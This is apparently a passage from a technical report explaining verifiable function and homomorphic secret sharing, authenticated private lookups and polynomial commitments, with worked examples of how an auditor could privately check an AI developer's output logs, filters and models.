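Tags can add little computation and communication because both values can sit at the same leaf of the tree. The key needs only a longer output correction, and the servers don't have to walk the tree twice. Colombo and colleagues tested their system, Keyd, on a public directory of 3.5 million encryption keys. When they added tags to private searches such as "how many keys are registered for addresses ending in @usenix.org?", the median search took less than 2% more time and bandwidth.

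For fetching a single record, Colombo and colleagues used a Merkle tree instead, a tree of hashes whose root is a fingerprint of the whole database. Each server sends the root, and the client stops if the roots differ. Otherwise it privately fetches the record along with the few hashes that connect it to the root. Fetching one encryption key took 1.11 seconds with the check and 1.10 without it. This method doesn't work for searches, because the servers would have to prepare and hash an answer to every possible search in advance.

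With both methods, one honest server is enough to expose a dishonest one. But the client learns only that its answer matches the honest server's copy of the data. If both servers received the same wrong input, they would evaluate their keys on it correctly, and the tag would match. In the point-function example, two servers that used input 0 instead of 2 would return shares of the result 0 and of the tag 17 × 0 = 0, and the client would accept. Tying the answer to the intended input and function requires something more, such as a commitment. Servers that collude can also forge any result. By pooling their shares, they get the result 5 and the tag 85, and dividing 85 by 5 modulo 101 gives them the multiplier 17.

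A tag normally convinces only someone who knows the secret number. Zhu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing*, let outsiders check as well, and suggest compliance auditing as a use. In one of their schemes the client publishes gᵏ, where g is a public element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out k from gᵏ. Anyone who has a result y and a tag t can then test whether

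gᵗ = (gᵏ)ʸ.

In the example, the test compares g⁸⁵ with (g¹⁷)⁵, which are equal. The test protects outsiders from a cheating server but not from a cheating client. An auditor who knows the 17 could announce a result of 8 with the tag 35, and the test would pass. If the developer doesn't trust the auditor to report the count honestly, the servers would also have to sign the shares they send.

*Verifiable Information-Theoretic Function Secret Sharing* (Kruglik, Dau and colleagues, 2024) combines the check on keys with a check on results. A group of servers that holds up to t of the keys can neither learn the function nor make the client accept a wrong value, even with unlimited computing power. But the scheme needs more servers and longer keys than the two-server tree, whose keys grow only with the number of digits in an input. Even before adding verification, hiding a point function from any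 two servers takes five servers if the keys are to grow no faster than the square root of the number of inputs.

### Tags in homomorphic secret sharing

Homomorphic secret sharing, which splits the input instead of the function, sometimes produces a tag by accident. In several existing schemes, the servers' output shares t₀ and t₁ are lists of numbers that satisfy

t₀ + t₁ = f(x) · sk,

where sk is a secret key whose first entry is 1. If sk were (1, 17) and f(x) were 5, for instance, the shares would add up to (5, 85). The first entry is the result and the second is a tag for it. The original designers needed the extra entries for the computation itself and discarded them at the end. Capitão, Dahari-Garbian and colleagues, in *Malicious Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Applications to DV-NIZK and More*, credit an earlier paper with noticing that a client who knows sk can use them to check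 the answer.

To turn a result of 0 into 1, a server would have to add the whole secret key, sk, to its share. A server that could do this would have recovered the key and could decrypt the client's input. Forging a result is therefore at least as hard as breaking the scheme's secrecy, provided that the servers don't collude.

The check also works when nobody knows all of sk, which would matter if the auditor and the developer ran the computation between themselves, each holding one piece of the key. Their output shares cancel if the result is 0, or after each party subtracts its piece of the key if the result is 1. Once the parties know what the result should be, they can check it without revealing their pieces of the key. Each reveals its output share, first subtracting its piece of the key if the result should be 1, and they see whether the two values cancel.

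However, most of these schemes occasionally give a wrong answer even when everyone follows the protocol. This happens because the servers repeatedly have to convert shares that wrap around at one number into shares that wrap around at a larger one. Suppose shares wrap around at 100 and run from −49 to 50. If the secret 3 is split into 20 and −17, conversion is safe because the shares add up to 3 without wrapping around. But if it is split into −48 and −49, the shares add up to −97, which equals 3 when numbers wrap around at 100 but not when they wrap around at 10,000.

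Only 2 of the 100 ways to split 3 cause this error, and with the much larger numbers in real schemes the chance is negligible for random shares. But a party that chooses its input after seeing the public keys can push its shares towards the edge of the range, and Capitão and colleagues note that it could then cause an error about half the time. In an audit, the developer could do this if it supplied the weights as one of the inputs. Whether an error occurs depends on the secret values, so the other party's reaction can reveal something about them. Capitão and colleagues show how to choose the setup so that, except with negligible probability, no input causes an error, but this makes the shares much larger.

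### What a rejection can reveal

A client that rejects a bad answer may still reveal part of its secret. Suppose a database owner signs every record, and a client privately fetches one record from a single server, using encryption to hide which one. The server guesses that the client wants record 7 and corrupts only that record. If the guess is right, the signature check fails, and the client complains or tries again. If the guess is wrong, the client accepts the record and carries on. Colombo and colleagues use this attack to show that adding signatures to an existing private lookup can make it less private.

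The remedy is to make the client reject any tampering, whichever record it requested. Tags achieve this in the two-server setting. Server B's key gives it a random-looking share at every record, including those the client doesn't want. If server B corrupts record 7, its answer changes by a random-looking amount and the tag almost certainly fails, whether or not the client wanted that record. Zhu and colleagues' publicly checkable schemes are also designed to resist selective failure. So is the scheme in Ke, Qin and Zhang's *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR* (2026), which doesn't depend on limits to the servers' computing power.

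An audit could leak information in the same way. If the prompt affects whether a run fails, the server could learn something about the prompt from a public report of the failure. The auditor can safely report every failure if the checks pass or fail independently of the prompt.

Boyle and colleagues considered a milder version of the problem, in which a dishonest client learns one bit about which inputs the servers are using. They argued that, for the cheater, the harm of getting caught usually outweighs the value of one bit. That argument is weaker for tags, because a failed tag doesn't identify which server cheated, and a server that expects no punishment has little reason to stop after learning one bit.

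### When every server may cheat

*Verifiable homomorphic secret sharing* (2018) introduced schemes in which several clients give a joint computation to several servers and any user can verify the output. According to *Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2024), most later work does not consider the case where all the servers cheat. The method in the 2024 paper keeps the result trustworthy even in that case, but secrecy still requires at least one honest server.

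The method replaces the tag with a succinct proof, a short string that a client can check much faster than it could repeat the computation. Nobody with realistic computing power can produce a valid proof of a false statement, so the check works even if the servers pool everything they know. The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals only that the statement is true.

Choudhuri and colleagues have the servers produce one joint proof that f(x) = y, instead of each proving that it evaluated its own share correctly. The joint proof covers a much simpler statement, because evaluating a share consists largely of cryptographic operations, and proving statements about those takes a lot of computation. However, whoever writes a proof that f(x) = y normally needs to know x, and neither server does.

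The servers can jointly produce a proof by using a proof system that splits into two stages. The first stage is ordinary arithmetic on x, so the servers can do it with homomorphic secret sharing, which gives each of them shares of some intermediate numbers. The second stage is cryptographic, but each server can apply it to its own shares, and the client can combine the two outputs into a proof. This works because the second stage mostly raises public values to the power of the intermediate numbers. For example, if one of those numbers is 12 and the servers hold the shares 5 and 7, server A computes Q⁵ and server B computes Q⁷, where Q is a public value. The client multiplies them and gets Q¹², as if one prover had known the 12. Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs, splits in this way.

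A malicious server might try to learn about x by sending a malformed piece of the proof and watching whether the client accepts. To prevent this, Choudhuri and colleagues require that, for any piece from the honest server, a cheating server can find only one piece that completes a valid proof, which is the one it should have sent. The client rejects if it sends any other piece, whatever x is.

The conversion works for any homomorphic secret sharing scheme that gives wrong answers with only negligible probability, but it has several costs:

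- The servers have to compute the proof's first stage as well as f, and both must be simple enough for the underlying scheme. Except in the heaviest schemes, that means computations with few steps in sequence.
- The security proof for Groth16 relies on an idealised model in which attackers can use the mathematical group only in limited ways. Choudhuri and colleagues also offer a version based on a more conventional assumption, but it covers only computations that repeat the same function on many inputs.
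- Schemes with a noticeable error rate don't qualify, and the authors leave them as an open problem.

The guarantee also depends on what the person checking the proof knows. A client who knows all of x can confirm that y = f(x). An outsider who knows only the public part of x can confirm only that some private input exists for which the function gives y. In an audit that treats the weights as a second secret input, the auditor knows only the prompt, and so could confirm only that some set of weights gives this answer to this prompt. That is almost worthless, because for nearly any answer there are weights that produce it. To be useful, the statement being proved would also have to tie the weights to a commitment. Choudhuri and colleagues promise a correct output even when every server is corrupt, but an auditor who can't see part of the input needs this commitment too.

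### One check from the key to the answer

A server that passes a check on its keys can still evaluate a different key afterwards, or change its share just before sending it. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents VeriFSS, a scheme that links key generation, the function in the key and every released share to the same run. The two servers generate their keys together, without a dealer, and the scheme stays secure if one of them is malicious.

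VeriFSS uses what the authors call a two-plane key, which shares a function with two outputs:

x ↦ (f(x), Λ · f(x)).

The secret number Λ serves the same purpose as k in the earlier example, so every evaluation comes with its own tag. A server that changes a share before releasing it fails the check on that tag.

The servers use the same tags to check the key itself. They compute weighted sums of the function's values over all inputs, much as Boyle and colleagues' servers computed z₁ and z₂. A malicious server might misreport its share of these sums, but the tags reveal this except with probability 3/|E|, where E is the set from which the servers draw a random challenge. The servers then check three equations between the sums to establish that the key belongs to a point function, with an error probability of at most 2n/|E| for n-bit inputs. The method extends to comparison functions, and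 to the tests and lookups built from point and comparison functions, including ReLU. Another extension handles arithmetic that wraps around at a power of two, where the simple tag fails.

For 16-bit inputs (65,536 possible values), a point-function key takes 5.7 milliseconds to generate and 3.3 milliseconds to certify. The finished key is 5.4% larger than one from a dealer-free scheme that assumes semi-honest servers. When the servers check many keys together, certification uses about 1,282 bytes of traffic per key. Over a connection with a 50-millisecond round trip, a session takes 1.15 seconds whether it certifies one key or 64, because most of that time is spent waiting for messages.

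These numbers are small for a lookup but large for a neural network. The hypothetical audit in the previous section needed a billion keys per server. At 9 milliseconds each, generating and certifying a billion keys one after another would take about 104 days, and certification alone would send about 1.3 terabytes between the servers. The servers could do much of this work in parallel, but the audit needed a different kind of key, comparison keys, with longer inputs.

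Xue, Liu and colleagues also attacked their own implementation. They introduced 1,400 deviations into key generation, 200 each of seven types, and separately forged keys, sums and released shares. VeriFSS rejected all the forgeries and every deviation of six types. It rejected the seventh type in only 105 of 200 trials, exactly those in which one particular bit of the hidden input was 1. The software behaved as the theory predicts for these attacks, but protection against other attacks depends on the security proof.

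The seventh type is another selective failure. A malicious server can choose one bit of the hidden input and deviate so that the run fails only if that bit is 1. If the run continues, the server knows that the bit is 0. The scheme's formal security definition allows this leak, and the paper says that the best earlier schemes of this kind leak as much. For a 16-bit point function, one bit cuts the number of possible hidden inputs from 65,536 to 32,768. In a ReLU test, the hidden value depends on the random number that masks the input, so a leaked bit can also reveal something about the input. But if the bits are random, each attempt has an even chance of stopping the run, and a server that tried this on ten keys would go undetected only about once in 1,024 times.

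## What ties an answer to a computation fixed in advance?

Suppose a developer's product scores each request for risk from 0 to 1,023 and allows only requests that score below 80. An auditor wants to test this filter, but the developer wants to keep the threshold secret, so the developer splits the comparison function into keys for two servers. However, it makes the keys for a threshold of 60, so the audited filter blocks more requests than the real one. The keys pass every check described so far because they belong to a valid comparison function. The servers evaluate them correctly, so the tags also match, and the auditor gets correct answers about a filter the product doesn't use.

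Cryptographers call this input substitution, and even protocols that protect against malicious parties permit it. The usual definition of security compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which all parties give their inputs to an honest referee, who computes the result. The real protocol is secure if a cheater can achieve nothing in it that they could not also achieve with the referee. But a developer can give the referee a threshold of 60 when it should be 80, and the referee cannot tell. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that even an auditor whom everyone trusts with their secrets could not guarantee a sound audit, because the parties might alter what they submit, deliberately or by mistake.

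Sahraei and Avestimehr (2020), in *Info-Commit*, consider a customer who sends data to a secret program on someone else's server. The customer can try the program on inputs with known answers, but the server could switch programs afterwards. Proving each answer correct would not prevent the switch, because a zero-knowledge proof would show only that some secret program gives that answer, as with the unseen weights in the previous section.

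For programs that amount to evaluating a polynomial, the remedy starts with a joint computation that gives the customer a private key, tied to one polynomial, for checking every later answer. The check needs no trusted third party and works even against a server with unlimited computing power. However, the server sees every input, so an auditor could not use this method with secret prompts. The customer also gradually learns about the polynomial, up to an amount that grows with the square of the number of questions. To hide the prompts as well, an audit has to combine a commitment with secret sharing.

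### Checking the shares against a commitment

In the most direct method, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights before the audit and later gives the servers shares of the weights. The servers then test, without revealing the weights, whether their shares match the commitment.

If the commitment is a hash, the servers have to run the hash function on their shares. The published hash is only a few dozen bytes long, but hash functions contain many nonlinear steps, and each one requires the servers to exchange messages.

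Pedersen commitments reduce that work. The developer commits to a number w by publishing gʷhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group and r is random. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. If the developer publishes one commitment per weight, the servers can choose a random multiplier for each weight, use their shares to compute the weighted sum, and check a single commitment to that sum against the matching combination of the published commitments. But the commitments take up more space than the weights.

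Lycklama and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the weights 3, 7 and 2, it is

P(z) = 3z + 7z² + 2z³.

The developer publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes P and later lets the developer prove what P equals at any given point. With arithmetic modulo 101, the check works as follows:

1. The developer, having shared its weights, commits to a random number, say 50, and gives the servers shares of that too.
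2. The servers agree on a random point, say z = 5.
3. They compute 50 + P(5) on their shares and reveal the result. P(5) is 15 + 175 + 250 = 440, which reduces to 36, so they reveal 86.
4. The developer proves that its committed polynomial and its committed random number add up to 86 at that point.

If the developer had shared the weights 4, 6 and 2 instead, the servers would have revealed 66, and the developer could not have proved that. The swap would go unnoticed only if the random point were 0 or 1, where the two polynomials agree. With d weights there are at most d such points. Real systems choose the point from numbers about 250 bits long, so even with billions of weights the chance of choosing one of them is negligible. The random 50 hides P(5), which alone would reveal something about the weights.

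The third step needs little communication, since each server only multiplies its shares by public powers of 5 and adds them up. The same test would work on the risk filter's keys. If the servers evaluate their keys at all 1,024 scores, they hold shares of the function's whole table and can treat its entries as the coefficients.

The check requires at least one server to follow the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues use the KZG commitment scheme, which also needs public parameters from a trusted setup. Anyone who kept the secret used to generate those parameters could forge proofs. Other polynomial commitments avoid the setup but take longer to verify.

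### Committing to each share separately

The developer can instead commit to each server's share. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) does this for differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. In the paper's example, a bank's customers split their transaction records among the bank's servers, and an outside auditor checks the statistics the servers publish. All the servers may be dishonest and colluding, so the auditor cannot rely on any of them for a correct result.

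Modulo 101, the secret 37 might have the shares 82 and 56. Its owner splits the random number r in the same way, into r₁ and r₂, and publishes a Pedersen commitment to each share. Anyone can multiply the two:

g⁸²hʳ¹ · g⁵⁶hʳ² = g¹³⁸hʳ¹⁺ʳ².

In a group where exponents wrap around at 101, the right-hand side is a commitment to 37. An auditor can therefore confirm that the shares belong to an earlier commitment without seeing either share. Each server checks that its share matches the published commitment to that share, then does its part of the computation and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the share. A failed proof identifies the server that cheated, which an authentication tag does not. Secrecy still depends on some of the servers not colluding.

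The servers' proofs are the slowest part of this method. Sun and He report that an earlier scheme of this kind took more than 30 minutes to release a single number under a strict privacy setting. Their scheme produces its proofs between 50 and about 4 million times faster, with the largest gains at the strictest settings. But each server in their scheme computes on its own shares without exchanging messages with the others. A neural network's multiplications require such messages, and each server would also have to prove that it had used them correctly.

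### A complete audit of an output log

If only the auditor's question is secret and the servers may read the data, hashing the data is enough to fix it in advance. Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer's model told a user how to make a poison, and the developer denies it. An auditor wants to check whether that answer is in the developer's log of past answers without revealing which answer it is looking for, since that could identify the user who complained.

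At the end of each month, the developer turns every answer into a 256-bit fingerprint. With a million answers, it might sort the fingerprints by their first 16 bits into 65,536 numbered buckets of about 15 each. It pads the buckets to the same size and builds a Merkle tree, hashing each bucket together with its number, then hashing the results in pairs until one root remains. It publishes the root with the date and gives copies of the log to two servers run by separate organisations. Each server rebuilds the tree, compares its root with the published one and checks that every fingerprint is in the right bucket.

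The auditor computes the fingerprint of the disputed answer and finds that it belongs in bucket 41,210. It makes a pair of keys for the point function that equals 1 at 41,210 and 0 elsewhere, and sends one key to each server. Each key is less than 300 bytes, by the formula given earlier.

The rest works like the private lookups above. Each server expands its key into a list of bits and XORs together the buckets marked with a 1, and the auditor XORs the two replies to recover bucket 41,210. Every bucket comes with the 16 hashes needed to connect it to the root, so each reply is about 2 kilobytes. The auditor computes the root from the bucket and these hashes, then compares it with the published root. If the two match, the auditor looks for the fingerprint in the bucket.

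If the fingerprint is there, the developer's denial was false. Otherwise, the committed log does not contain the answer, at least not word for word.

Suppose server B has deleted the fingerprint from its copy of bucket 41,210. If server B's list has a 0 for that bucket, the deletion does not affect its reply, and the auditor still recovers the true bucket. If the list has a 1, the recovered data no longer hashes to the published root, and the auditor rejects it. Server B can already see this bit in its own list, and the bit looks equally random whichever bucket the auditor wants, so server B learns nothing new from the rejection. The buckets need to carry their numbers because, as Colombo and colleagues warn, a server might otherwise swap or duplicate records undetected.

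A stale log is more dangerous. If only server B uses last month's log, the replies are inconsistent and the auditor almost certainly rejects them. But if both servers use last month's log, the auditor recovers a valid bucket from last month. Colombo and colleagues' client would accept this bucket because it checks only that the servers' roots agree. An auditor should therefore use the dated root that the developer published. It also has to make sure that the developer has shown everyone the same root. Colombo and colleagues suggest that clients could compare roots, or that the data's owner could publish them in a tamper-resistant public log.

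With the right root, even two colluding servers cannot forge the contents of a bucket. However, they can compare their lists to learn which bucket the auditor wanted, narrowing the search to about 15 answers. Either server can also block the audit by sending nonsense.

The developer can still leave the poison instructions out of the log before publishing the root. To test for omissions, the auditor could question the model through ordinary accounts and later look up the answers in the log. If the developer had left out 1% of answers at random, 300 lookups would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing answer. A dishonest developer would be more likely to leave out harmful answers, so the auditor should ask questions that tend to produce them.

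The necessary software exists as a prototype. In the test described earlier, Colombo and colleagues fetched an encryption key in 1.11 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for an ordinary download with no privacy. Their database was about 3 gigabytes, while the log in this example, including the hashes, would take up about 134 megabytes on each server. The check adds more overhead when records are small, because the hashes make up a larger part of each record. For one-kilobyte records, a checked lookup took up to 2.9 times as long as an unchecked one and used up to 1.8 times the bandwidth. The research group, DEDIS, published its code for these experiments as *Authenticated PIR*, with a warning that it is not ready for production and might contain security vulnerabilities.

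#### Counts, public checks and a single server

Some questions require a search of the whole log, such as how many answers the developer's own filter flagged during a week the auditor prefers not to name. A Merkle tree does not work for searches, so the auditor has to use authentication tags, which protect the auditor only if at least one server is honest. On 3.5 million records, Colombo and colleagues' tagged searches took 8 to 48 seconds on one processor core per server. A tag alone does not tie the count to the published root, but each server can send the root of its own copy with its reply, and the honest server's root will be the true one.

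To convince other people, the auditor can publish the bucket and its hashes after the investigation, and anyone can check them against the developer's root. The auditor cannot forge this evidence, but must reveal the bucket to use it. Zhu and colleagues' schemes let outsiders check a count without seeing the question. On databases of 10 to 45 million records, the schemes added at most about 10% to the client's computing time and 2% to the servers', compared with tags that only the client can check. But an auditor who knows the secret multiplier could forge such a count.

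A digest, which is a short public value computed from the whole database, can even remove the need for a second server. In one of Colombo and colleagues' schemes, the database is a list of bits, and each position j has a public group element hⱼ. The digest d is the product of the elements at positions where the bit is 1. To read bit i, the client picks random numbers r and t and sends the server hⱼʳ for every position except i, where it sends hᵢʳ⁺ᵗ. The server cannot tell which position is different. It multiplies together the elements it received at positions where the bit is 1, which gives

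dʳ if bit i is 0, and dʳ · hᵢᵗ if bit i is 1.

The client knows d, r and t, so it can recognise both results, and it rejects anything else. The developer could host the log itself, without relying on two organisations to promise not to collude. But reading one bit from a one-gigabyte database this way took more than an hour. A faster version, based on different mathematics, was still 30 to 100 times slower than the best single-server lookup that doesn't check the answer.

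### Arc: auditing a prediction after the fact

In the log example, the servers can read the data. Lycklama and colleagues' system, Arc, covers the harder case in which the model, its training data and the user's input are all secret. Suppose several banks use secret sharing to jointly train a credit model on their customers' records, and someone the model rejects for a loan asks for an explanation months later. By then the servers have deleted their shares, so all the parties have to submit their data again, and any of them could submit something different.

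Arc prevents this by issuing a receipt at each stage. During training, each bank commits to its data. The servers check the shares against these commitments, train the model, commit to the result, and sign all the commitments. When the applicant requests a decision, the servers check the model against its commitment, compute the answer, and commit to the application and the answer. The applicant keeps a receipt containing all the commitments and signatures, which is 720 bytes regardless of the model's size.

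In an audit, the applicant, the model's owner and the banks resubmit their data as new shares. The servers check the signatures, test all the shares against the commitments with the polynomial method, and only then compute the explanation. Arc's imaginary referee keeps a list of every model and every prediction, and refuses to audit anything not on it. This restriction also stops an applicant from requesting audits of invented predictions, which could reveal information about the model.

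Arc also deals with servers that try to block an audit. Lycklama and colleagues require the audit stage to identify whoever caused a failure, which ordinary security with abort does not do. Protocols that do this are slower, so the servers start with a faster one and switch only if a run fails. The commitments guarantee that the second run uses the same data as the first.

Lycklama and colleagues tested four audits:

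- The robustness audit adds random noise to the input many times and tests whether the prediction stays the same.
- The fairness audit does the same with inputs that the model ought to treat alike, such as two applicants who differ only in sex.
- An attribution audit estimates how much each training example contributed to the prediction.
- An explanation audit estimates how much each feature of the input, such as income, contributed.

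An audit's output can itself reveal secrets. An attribution that points to particular training examples, for instance, reveals something about the banks' customers.

To measure the overhead of the checks, Lycklama and colleagues compared the polynomial method with hashing and with one Pedersen commitment per number. The times below are for training with three semi-honest servers on a fast local network. Some of the longer times are extrapolated from shorter runs.

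| Model | Weights | Training on shares | Added by polynomial check | Added by hashing | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, predicting income | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| LeNet, reading digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant, classifying images | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
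| BERT, processing text | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

For a single prediction, the polynomial check takes at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but this is only a few seconds for small models and a few minutes for BERT. Hashing took more than 30 hours for one prediction by the AlexNet variant over a simulated long-distance connection. The commitments require shares that wrap around at a large prime, and converting to these from shares that wrap around at 2⁶⁴ takes between 35% and 66% of the polynomial check's time.

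Lycklama and colleagues note that the servers can check the model's shares once and keep them for later predictions, so an auditor with 1,000 prompts would not have to repeat the check for each one. But the work of converting and checking the shares grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with 85 billion weights, a thousand times as many as BERT, it would take a few days instead of a few minutes unless the servers split the work among more machines. The computation itself is a greater obstacle. Lycklama and colleagues did not run their audits on BERT with malicious servers and a long-distance connection, because that combination was at the limit of what secret-shared machine learning could do.

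## Which functions can be shared this way, and why do neural networks fall outside?

So far the servers have looked up records, counted matches and compared numbers with a threshold. To audit a language model, they need to evaluate the model itself. Whether they can do this without exchanging messages depends on the function. Cryptographers usually describe complicated functions as circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit is shallow if every path from input to output passes through only a few gates.

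The table runs from the simplest functions to the most general, in roughly the same order as *Function Secret Sharing and Homomorphic Secret Sharing*, a survey chapter from 2021. The function is secret and the servers can read the input in the first three rows, while in the last three the input is secret and the servers know the function. In those last three rows, a secret model must therefore be supplied as a second secret input.

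| Functions | Basis for secrecy | Size of each server's key or share | Check on the result | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Pseudorandom generator | About 130 bits per binary digit of the input | Tag | Is this string on a blocklist? |
| Intervals | Pseudorandom generator | About twice as much | Tag | How many scores exceed a threshold? |
| Small decision trees | Pseudorandom generator | About 128 bits per node | Tag in each leaf | Whom does a lender's secret rule reject? |
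| Polynomials of low degree | Extra servers, or noisy equations that are hard to solve | Little more than the input with extra servers; otherwise grows steeply with the degree | Spare servers, or a tag that raises the degree by one | What score does a small credit model return? |
| Branching programs and shallow circuits | Hard problems from number theory or lattices | Several kilobytes per input number in one scheme | Built-in tag, or a proof | Does a secret word filter block this secret prompt? |
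| All circuits | Fully homomorphic encryption | Grows with the input, and in some versions with the circuit | Built-in tag, or a proof | What does the language model answer? |

### What a pseudorandom generator can do

Boyle and colleagues showed in 2016 that the tree construction for point functions extends to decision trees. Suppose a lender asks five yes-or-no questions about each applicant, in a fixed order. One rule rejects anyone with at least one of five warning signs, and another rejects only people with all five. Both rules are chains of five questions with an exit after each, so a server cannot tell from its key which rule the lender uses. It can see the shape of the tree and the question at each node. The chain has 11 nodes, counting the exits, so a key is about 176 bytes. Whoever makes the keys can store a tag beside the decision in each leaf.

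Numerical limits are harder. If a rule accepts only applicants whose income and debt both lie in secret ranges, the tree has to test the bits of one number and then, at each exit, the bits of the other. With d features of n bits each, the key grows as nᵈ. For ten-bit numbers, two features take about 1.6 kilobytes and ten features about 160 gigabytes, ignoring constant factors.

Using more servers can shorten the keys. A rule with two conditions is the product of two functions. If each function has two keys, the product has four terms, like the product of two shared secrets earlier. Four servers can each hold one key for each function and compute one term. The key lengths then add instead of multiplying, but each further condition doubles the number of servers, so ten conditions require 1,024 servers.

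There is some evidence that this approach cannot be extended much further with a pseudorandom generator. If function secret sharing covered the decryption step of an ordinary cipher, two parties could use it to run a wide range of joint computations while exchanging far less data than the size of the computation. When cryptographers noticed this, the only known way to do so was with fully homomorphic encryption, a much heavier tool. The survey chapter treats this as evidence, though not proof, that general functions need stronger assumptions.

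Checks on keys work for even fewer functions than the keys themselves. Capitão and colleagues point out that these checks rely on a pattern in the outputs, such as a nonzero value at only one point, and the outputs of a general function have no such pattern.

### Polynomials need more servers as their degree rises

A polynomial uses only addition and multiplication. Its degree is the largest number of variables that it multiplies together in one term. A simple credit model might multiply each feature of an applicant by a weight and add the results. This model has degree 1 if only the features are secret, and degree 2 if the weights are secret as well.

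Shamir's secret sharing, which dates from 1979, can evaluate polynomials without any assumption about computing power. To hide the number 5 from any single server, its owner picks a random line that equals 5 at zero, say 5 + 3z. Server 1 gets the line's value at z = 1, server 2 its value at z = 2, and so on, so three servers get 8, 11 and 14. One share reveals nothing about the 5, but any two determine the line. (Real systems do this modulo a large prime.)

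Now suppose each server squares its share. The results, 64, 121 and 196, lie on the curve

(5 + 3z)² = 25 + 30z + 9z².

At zero this curve equals 25, which is the right answer. But it takes three points to determine a curve with a z² term, so the client needs all three servers' results:

3 × 64 − 3 × 121 + 196 = 25.

To keep a secret from any t servers that pool their shares, the owner must use a random curve of degree t instead of a line. A polynomial of degree D multiplies up to D of these curves. The result is a curve of degree Dt, which takes Dt + 1 points to determine, so the computation needs Dt + 1 servers. The credit model with secret weights and secret features needs three servers if none of them pool their shares. A fourth server would provide an integrity check, because a single wrong share would not lie on the same curve as the other three.

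The comparison functions of Kruglik and colleagues follow the same formula, but the designer chooses the degree D. A higher degree requires more servers but shortens the keys, because key length grows with the D-th root of the number of possible inputs. For a million possible inputs, that root is 1,000 when D is 2 and 100 when D is 3.

### The degree of a twelve-layer network

Suppose a network has twelve layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and then squares every result. Squaring replaces ReLU here because squaring is a polynomial.

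Multiplying by public weights does not change the degree, but squaring doubles it. The input has degree 1, so after twelve layers the degree is 2¹² = 4,096.

If the weights are secret, multiplying by a weight adds 1 to the degree before the squaring doubles it. A degree of d therefore becomes 2(d + 1), and the degrees run 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on. Adding 2 to each gives 3, 6, 12, 24, which doubles every time, so after k layers the degree is

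3 × 2ᵏ − 2.

For twelve layers this is 3 × 4,096 − 2 = 12,286.

Even if no two servers pool their shares, the network needs 4,097 servers with public weights and 12,287 with secret ones. Keeping the shared values secret from any two servers that do pool their shares raises these numbers to 8,193 and 24,573. An auditor would struggle to find even a handful of independent organisations to run the servers.

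Language models are harder to share this way. Each attention layer, which combines information from different words, compares two quantities that depend on the prompt by multiplying them, then multiplies the result by a third such quantity. This triples the degree, even without the nonlinear function that normally turns the comparisons into attention weights. Twelve such layers would reach degree 3¹² = 531,441 if the model's parameters were public.

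Using ReLU itself instead of squaring makes the polynomial's degree impractically large. In arithmetic modulo 101, with 51 to 100 standing for negative numbers, ReLU is zero at 51 values, namely 0 and the 50 negative ones. Modulo a prime, a polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so ReLU has degree at least 51. Modulo a prime near 2⁶⁴, its degree is at least 2⁶³, or about nine billion billion.

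Networks also have to round. A computer that works with one decimal place calculates 1.5 × 2.5 as 15 × 25 = 375, which stands for 3.75, and then drops the last digit to return to one decimal place. Without rounding, the numbers would get longer in every layer. For example, an 8-bit number squared twelve times has about 32,768 bits.

The servers cannot round a secret by each rounding their own share. With numbers that wrap around at 100, the secret 37 might have the shares 82 and 55. Dropping the last digits gives 8 and 5, which add up to 13 instead of 3, because the sum of the original shares wraps around and the sum of the rounded shares does not. Rounding also has a high degree as a polynomial. Modulo 101, dropping the last digit gives neighbouring inputs the same output in 90 of 101 cases, so the difference between neighbouring outputs is zero at 90 values. A nonzero polynomial with 90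 zeros has degree at least 90, and taking the difference lowers the degree by at least one, so the rounding function has degree at least 91.

### Polynomials with only two servers

Two servers can evaluate a polynomial without communicating if the owner of the inputs secret-shares every product of inputs the polynomial might use. There are 231 such products for a polynomial of degree 2 in 20 variables, counting single variables and the constant, but about 4 × 10²⁹ for one of degree 4,096 in 10 variables.

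A better method hides the inputs behind random numbers. Suppose the secrets are 5 and 4, and their owner adds 30 to the first and 20 to the second. The servers see 35 and 24, and they hold shares of 30, 20 and the product 600. They can compute shares of

35 × 24 − 35 × 20 − 24 × 30 + 600 = 20,

which is 5 × 4. Every multiplication here involves at most one shared number, so the servers do not have to talk.

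The servers still need shares of all the products of the random numbers, but they can store these in compressed form. A public formula generates the random-looking numbers from a long list that is almost entirely zeros. This relies on learning parity with noise, the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve random linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Products of entries from the list are also mostly zero, so a few point-function keys can describe them.

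The shares become short, but the servers' work still grows roughly as n²ᵈ for n inputs and degree d, according to the survey chapter. With 1,000 inputs, the servers need about 10¹² steps for degree 2 and 10¹⁸ for degree 3. In *Multiparty Homomorphic Secret Sharing and More from LPN and MQ*, Couteau, Kumar and Ye (2025) extend the evaluation of low-degree polynomials to any number of servers by also assuming that certain systems of quadratic equations are hard to solve, but the degree must still be fixed and low.

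### Programs that cannot multiply two intermediate results

An audit has inputs from two owners, the developer's weights and the auditor's prompts. The survey chapter notes that homomorphic secret sharing for inputs from several owners has so far always required heavier assumptions than a pseudorandom generator. With these assumptions, the servers can also evaluate much richer functions, in the form of restricted-multiplication programs. Such a program can do four things:

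- load an input into memory
- add two values in memory
- multiply a value in memory by an input
- output a value from memory.

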